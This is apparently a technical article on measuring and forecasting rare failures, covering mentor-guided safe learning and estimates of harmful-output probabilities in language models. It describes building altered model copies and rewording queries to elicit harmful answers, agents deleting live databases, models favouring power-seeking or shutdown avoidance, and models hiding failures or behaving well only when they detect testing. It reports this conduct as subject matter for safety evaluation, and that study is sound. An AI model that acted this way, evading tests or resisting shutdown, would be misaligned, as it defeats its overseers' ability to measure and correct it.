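The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and occasionally asks the mentor what to do, so that it can favour the policies that agree with the mentor. It also asks before taking an action if the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took that action. The weights limit how often the agent errs, and the distance rule limits how dangerous each error can be. Together they make the total regret and the rate of asking approach zero.

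The 2025 paper extends the guarantee to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some actions are irreversible. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and lives with the consequences of their own actions. This matters because some earlier definitions would count an agent as successful even if it were trapped in a permanently bad state, since no action there could do any better.

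Neither guarantee depends on how rare catastrophes are. The agent asks when a situation is unfamiliar, so the amount of human labour depends on how varied the world is. This is a major advantage over human blocking, but the world may be too varied for it to help much. If ten numbers describe each situation, cutting the rate of asking tenfold takes about 10²² times as many rounds under the 2025 bound (ignoring logarithms) and 10⁴² times as many under the 2024 bound. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest that starting with existing data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

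They also acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is a major unsolved problem. If the delivery robot's camera records black ice as an ordinary wet road, the robot will treat the road as familiar and drive at the speed its mentor chose in the rain.

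## Rare failures in language models

Language models answer billions of queries a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). At that scale, failures far rarer than the delivery robot's crash still happen. A behaviour with a probability of one in a billion has a 63 percent chance of occurring at least once in a billion independent runs.

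A single failure can cause serious harm when the model is an agent that runs code and operates other software by itself. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give the example of an agent that deletes a company's live database. By the rule of three, showing that the probability of failure per run, p, is below one in a billion would take 3 billion runs without a failure.

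### Rare queries and rare answers

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually drawing each token at random according to probabilities it calculates. In the notation p = E[c(X, Z)], X is now the query and Z is the randomness in those draws.

A failure can be rare because few queries cause it or because each query seldom does. Suppose that 1 query in a million always produces a harmful answer, or that every query has a 1 in a million chance of producing one. The probability p that a random query produces a harmful answer is the same in both cases. But a tester who sends a single query a million times has a 63 percent chance of seeing the failure in the second case and almost no chance in the first. Engineers could block the bad queries in the first case, but in the second there is no particular query to block.

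Angell and colleagues showed how much a test can miss when it checks only one answer per query. They sent 313 harmful queries to five openly available models with safety training. Each model first answered by picking the most probable token at every step, then generated 10,000 randomly sampled answers to the same query. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

| Model | Harmful queries answered, one attempt | Answered at least once in 10,000 attempts |
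|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's mistakes could explain some of the increase. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63 percent of queries. Its error rate is probably lower, because it flagged only 18 percent of queries for Olmo-3-7B.

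### Forecasting from a small test

If a model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 test queries, recording only whether each answer was harmful leaves no trend to extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a harmful answer. This is f(x) from importance sampling, with x now a query. It varies between queries even when every answer in the test is harmless, so it provides a graded score.

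They convert each elicitation probability into a score,

s = −ln(−ln f(x)),

and plot the share of queries that score above each value. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls on roughly a straight line:

ln(share above s) ≈ as + b, with a below zero.

The forecast fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. In a deployment of n queries, the top query should be at about the level that a share 1/n of queries exceeds. Setting the share to 1/n gives

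sₙ = −(ln n + b)/a,

and the forecast elicitation probability is exp(−exp(−sₙ)). (The published formula has a minus sign before b, but the equation of the line requires a plus.)

For example, suppose that 1 test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. Along the line through these two points, −ln f falls by a third for every tenfold increase in n.

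| Number of queries | −ln f | Highest elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in a million | test |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 | forecast |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution, whatever the distribution of the individual values. One of the three is the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of exceeding a high value s is

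1 − exp(−e^(−(s − m)/β)) ≈ e^(−(s − m)/β),

where m and β set its position and width. The logarithm of the right-hand side is a straight line in s. The theory does not establish that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel type. Jones and colleagues argue for it by analogy with the way a language model's errors shrink during training, so the main support for the line is how well it predicts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

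The main experiment covered requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. A language model wrote up to 100,000 queries for each substance, and Jones and colleagues used a small set of queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a large set. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful answer.

Eighty-six percent of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, 72 percent were. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

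The average error of the forecasts across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72 percent of forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28 percent must have been off by more than three on average.

A second experiment used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model, and multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Where no prompt in the test had made the model favour the misaligned choice, the forecasts were off by an average factor of about 1.5 (0.19 orders of magnitude), compared with about 1.9 (0.28) for the baseline. These forecasts are much closer, though a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does when it can act freely.

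Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that a model produces the behaviour at least once during a deployment, if it answers each query once. This chance can be high even if no single query is likely to elicit the behaviour. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting it, the chance that it occurs at least once is 63 percent.

The method assumes that the highest scores in the test follow the same pattern as the even higher scores that will occur in deployment. Suppose 1 query in 50,000 contains an odd phrase that always triggers the behaviour, while all other queries follow the pattern. A test of 900 queries has a 98 percent chance of missing the phrase, in which case its ten highest scores cannot be used to detect it. A deployment of 90,000 queries has an 83 percent chance of including it.

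### Sampling from an altered model

Forecasts of this kind require the elicitation probabilities of many queries, and for realistic harms a tester has to estimate each probability from repeated answers. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to need fewer answers, which they sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. A tester with access to the model's parameters can calculate exactly how probable an answer is under both models, and therefore its importance weight, whereas a tester of self-driving cars has to estimate how often other drivers swerve.

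Angell and colleagues build the copy by comparing the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless examples, then adding the average difference to its activations as it writes. They can also blend the copy's token probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. Both options keep the weights from varying too much.

The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain Monte Carlo, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. These estimates were checked against a plain sample of 10,000 answers per query. If the probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000, such a sample contains one on average, so it cannot confirm estimates of much lower probabilities.

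Estimates that take less computation made it practical to test how much the wording of a query affects the risk of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues used another model to reword each query in 25 ways that were not meant to defeat the safeguards. For one query to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The first figure is far too small to check by ordinary sampling, but sampling did confirm that the riskiest wordings produced harmful answers after fewer attempts. Testing only one wording of each query can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the risk in use.

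They then used 30 percent of the reworded queries to predict the worst risk among the other 70 percent, with good results. This was easier than predicting the risk of new questions because the split was random, so the first group contained several other wordings of nearly every question in the second.

### Iterative unalignment

Angell and colleagues need harmful examples to build the altered copy and harmful answers to tune it. For a failure with a probability of one in a billion, a tester may have neither. Yang and colleagues avoid this by training the copy with a search signal, a graded measure that is informative even when no output contains the failure. Their method, iterative unalignment, works as follows:

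1. Start with an exact copy of the model and have it write 128 outputs.
2. Calculate the search signal for each output. If the failure is that a certain token appears, the signal is the average log-probability that the copy gave this token at each step, whether or not it wrote it.
3. Calculate a penalty for each output by adding up, over all its tokens, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the copy's token probabilities and the original's.
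4. Adjust the copy's parameters to increase the average of the signal minus λ times the penalty.
5. Raise λ if the importance weights have become too uneven, as measured by effective sample size, and lower it if they are more even than necessary.
6. After 300 rounds, stop training, draw new outputs from the copy and estimate p with the usual weights.

Without the penalty, the copy would learn one easy way to produce the failure and repeat it. Other ways of producing it would become rarer in the test than in normal use, and their weights would be enormous.

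The signal doesn't have to match the failure exactly. Suppose an agent fails by gaining extra permissions and then issuing a destructive delete command. A signal that rewards the delete command alone would waste some samples on harmless attempts made without the permissions. A signal that is too narrow is worse, because it can steer the copy away from some real failures.

Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). They chose artificial events, such as a certain token appearing in a short continuation of "Once upon a time", because they could check the answers. At every step of an ordinary run, the model calculates a probability for the token. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an accurate estimate of the event's probability p, even if the token never appears. For the rarest event, with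 a probability of about one in a billion, the standard error was 1.3 percent.

The table shows how many outputs GPT-2 Small needed for 95 percent of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true value. The last column compares total computing time, including training.

| Event | Probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Altered copy | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, in 10 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 times |
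| One token, in 50 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
| Three tokens in order, in 10 | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three tokens in any order, in 10 | 1 in 270,000 | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |

For single tokens in this range of probabilities, the overall gain stayed above 800-fold at every level of accuracy that Yang and colleagues plotted. The advantage depends on the event being rare, because training takes the same amount of computation however common the event is. For a three-token sequence with a probability of about 1 in 10,000, plain Monte Carlo was faster.

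The gains for three-token events are probably a better guide to real failures, which seldom depend on one word. Even these gains may be larger than would be seen in practice, since the researchers knew exactly which tokens to reward. Testing Gemma-2 also took about four times as many outputs as testing GPT-2 Small for single tokens of similar rarity, and Gemma-2's outputs were only ten tokens long.

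Yang and colleagues acknowledge that evenly spread weights among the observed failures do not prove that the copy covers the unobserved ones. The same problem arose when the delivery robot's tester overlooked glare.

### Estimating how often an input triggers a failure

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests methods for estimating how often a random input makes a small model, with one, two or four layers, output a particular token. The models always output the most probable token, so whether that particular token appears depends only on the input. Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities, which were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

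The importance-sampling methods calculate which changes to the input would make the target token more likely, and draw inputs with those changes more often. Activation extrapolation instead estimates the token's probability without searching for an input that triggers it. One version runs the model on ordinary inputs, splits each internal activation into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

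Importance sampling gave the better estimates, but Wu and Hilton argue that it would fail on a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code derived from the input. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating all codes as equally likely.

Searches also fail in practice. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) report that input search often finds no trigger for the rarest tokens and returns an estimate of zero. Their own method applies multilevel splitting to the activations. It tends to give fewer zeros but relies on an approximate model of how activations vary.

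Which method is best depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. Wu and Hilton score an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high receives a penalty of 1.4. Under these penalties, the recombination method could do better than multilevel splitting because the recombination method's errors were mostly overestimates. When Parulekar and Liu penalised both errors about equally, multilevel splitting did better on two of the three models and about as well on the third. For a catastrophic failure, a tester might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

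### Training for very low failure rates

Adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model fail and trains the model on them. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) described how to apply it to language models when even one failure is unacceptable. The aim is to train a model that avoids catastrophic failures and still performs well on average. The paper assumes that some form of oversight, such as careful human checking, can recognise a catastrophe in any example but is too expensive to use on every output after release.

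Human checkers might examine a few tens of thousands of outputs during training, while the released model produces hundreds of millions. Suppose they check 30,000 random outputs and find no failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000, which would mean about 30,000 failures in 300 million outputs.

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* therefore proposes two substitutes for p: the failure rate on examples designed to cause failures, and how hard it is to find a new example that causes one. Neither can be converted into a failure probability, but both can show whether training has helped against a given style of attack. That improvement may not extend to other attacks. KataGo's repair, for example, worked against the original attacker but not against a slightly retrained one.

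Wu and Hilton suggest training a model to lower its estimated failure probability directly. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this is essentially adversarial training, since the method has to find failures before it can train on them. Activation extrapolation could also reduce failures that no search can find. But training could exploit the estimator's errors. If the estimate assumes that two parts of an activation are independent, a model could lower the estimate by making them depend on each other, without changing the actual failure probability.

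Wu and Hilton did not test this kind of training, and the methods of Jones, Angell, Yang and their colleagues measure failures without training against them. The 2025 work on reducing undesirable outputs with probabilistic inference is a closer successor because it trains the model on rare failures. Yang and colleagues suggest that the failures their altered copies produce could also guide later safety training.

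### Applying these methods to long-running agents

Rare failures matter most in agents that work for hours, but nearly all of these experiments used short answers. The methods can transfer to these agents only if a program can recognise the failure, the test resembles real use, and the importance weights remain stable over long outputs.

Some failures are easy to recognise, such as running a destructive command, which shows up in the agent's log. Others, such as subtly misleading a user, require a judge, and the judge's error rate limits how accurately anyone can estimate p. If the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless run in 10,000, the estimate will be about 1 in 10,000 even if the agent never fails. The judge can also miss real failures, and Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned model might hide them.

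Matching the test to real use is harder. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but note that attackers adapt and users find new applications. They suggest updating the forecasts during deployment with the queries people send. An agent's inputs also depend on its earlier actions, because it reads the results of every command it runs. Angell and colleagues propose simulating the user's side of a conversation. The weights would then correct for changes to the model, but not for differences between simulated and real users.

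A model might also behave well only when it detects signs that it is being tested. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment input at least a tiny probability. The failure could then be extremely rare in the test but common in deployment, so the tester would need both a very sensitive method and a definition of catastrophe that no model could meet by accident.

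The most serious technical obstacle is that the weights are multiplied together, as in long driving simulations, here once for every token. If each token raises the average squared weight by 1 percent, 50 tokens raise it by a factor of 1.6, 1,000 tokens by about 21,000, and 10,000 tokens by about 10⁴³. Models that reason at length before answering have the same problem, because their reasoning also consists of tokens. Yang and colleagues kept the weights under control for up to 50 tokens, far fewer than an agent writes in an hour.

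Only the tokens that the altered copy writes contribute factors to this product, so a long input is not a problem by itself. A tester could therefore let the original agent work normally until it reaches a dangerous moment, and use the altered copy only for the next few tokens. If 1 run in 1,000 gives an agent permission to delete a database, and the agent deletes it in one in a million of those runs, the probability of deletion per run is one in a billion. The tester can measure the first probability with ordinary runs and the second with importance sampling. As with the critical moments in driving tests, this requires knowing in advance which moments are dangerous, and it would miss a failure that builds up over thousands of harmless-looking steps.
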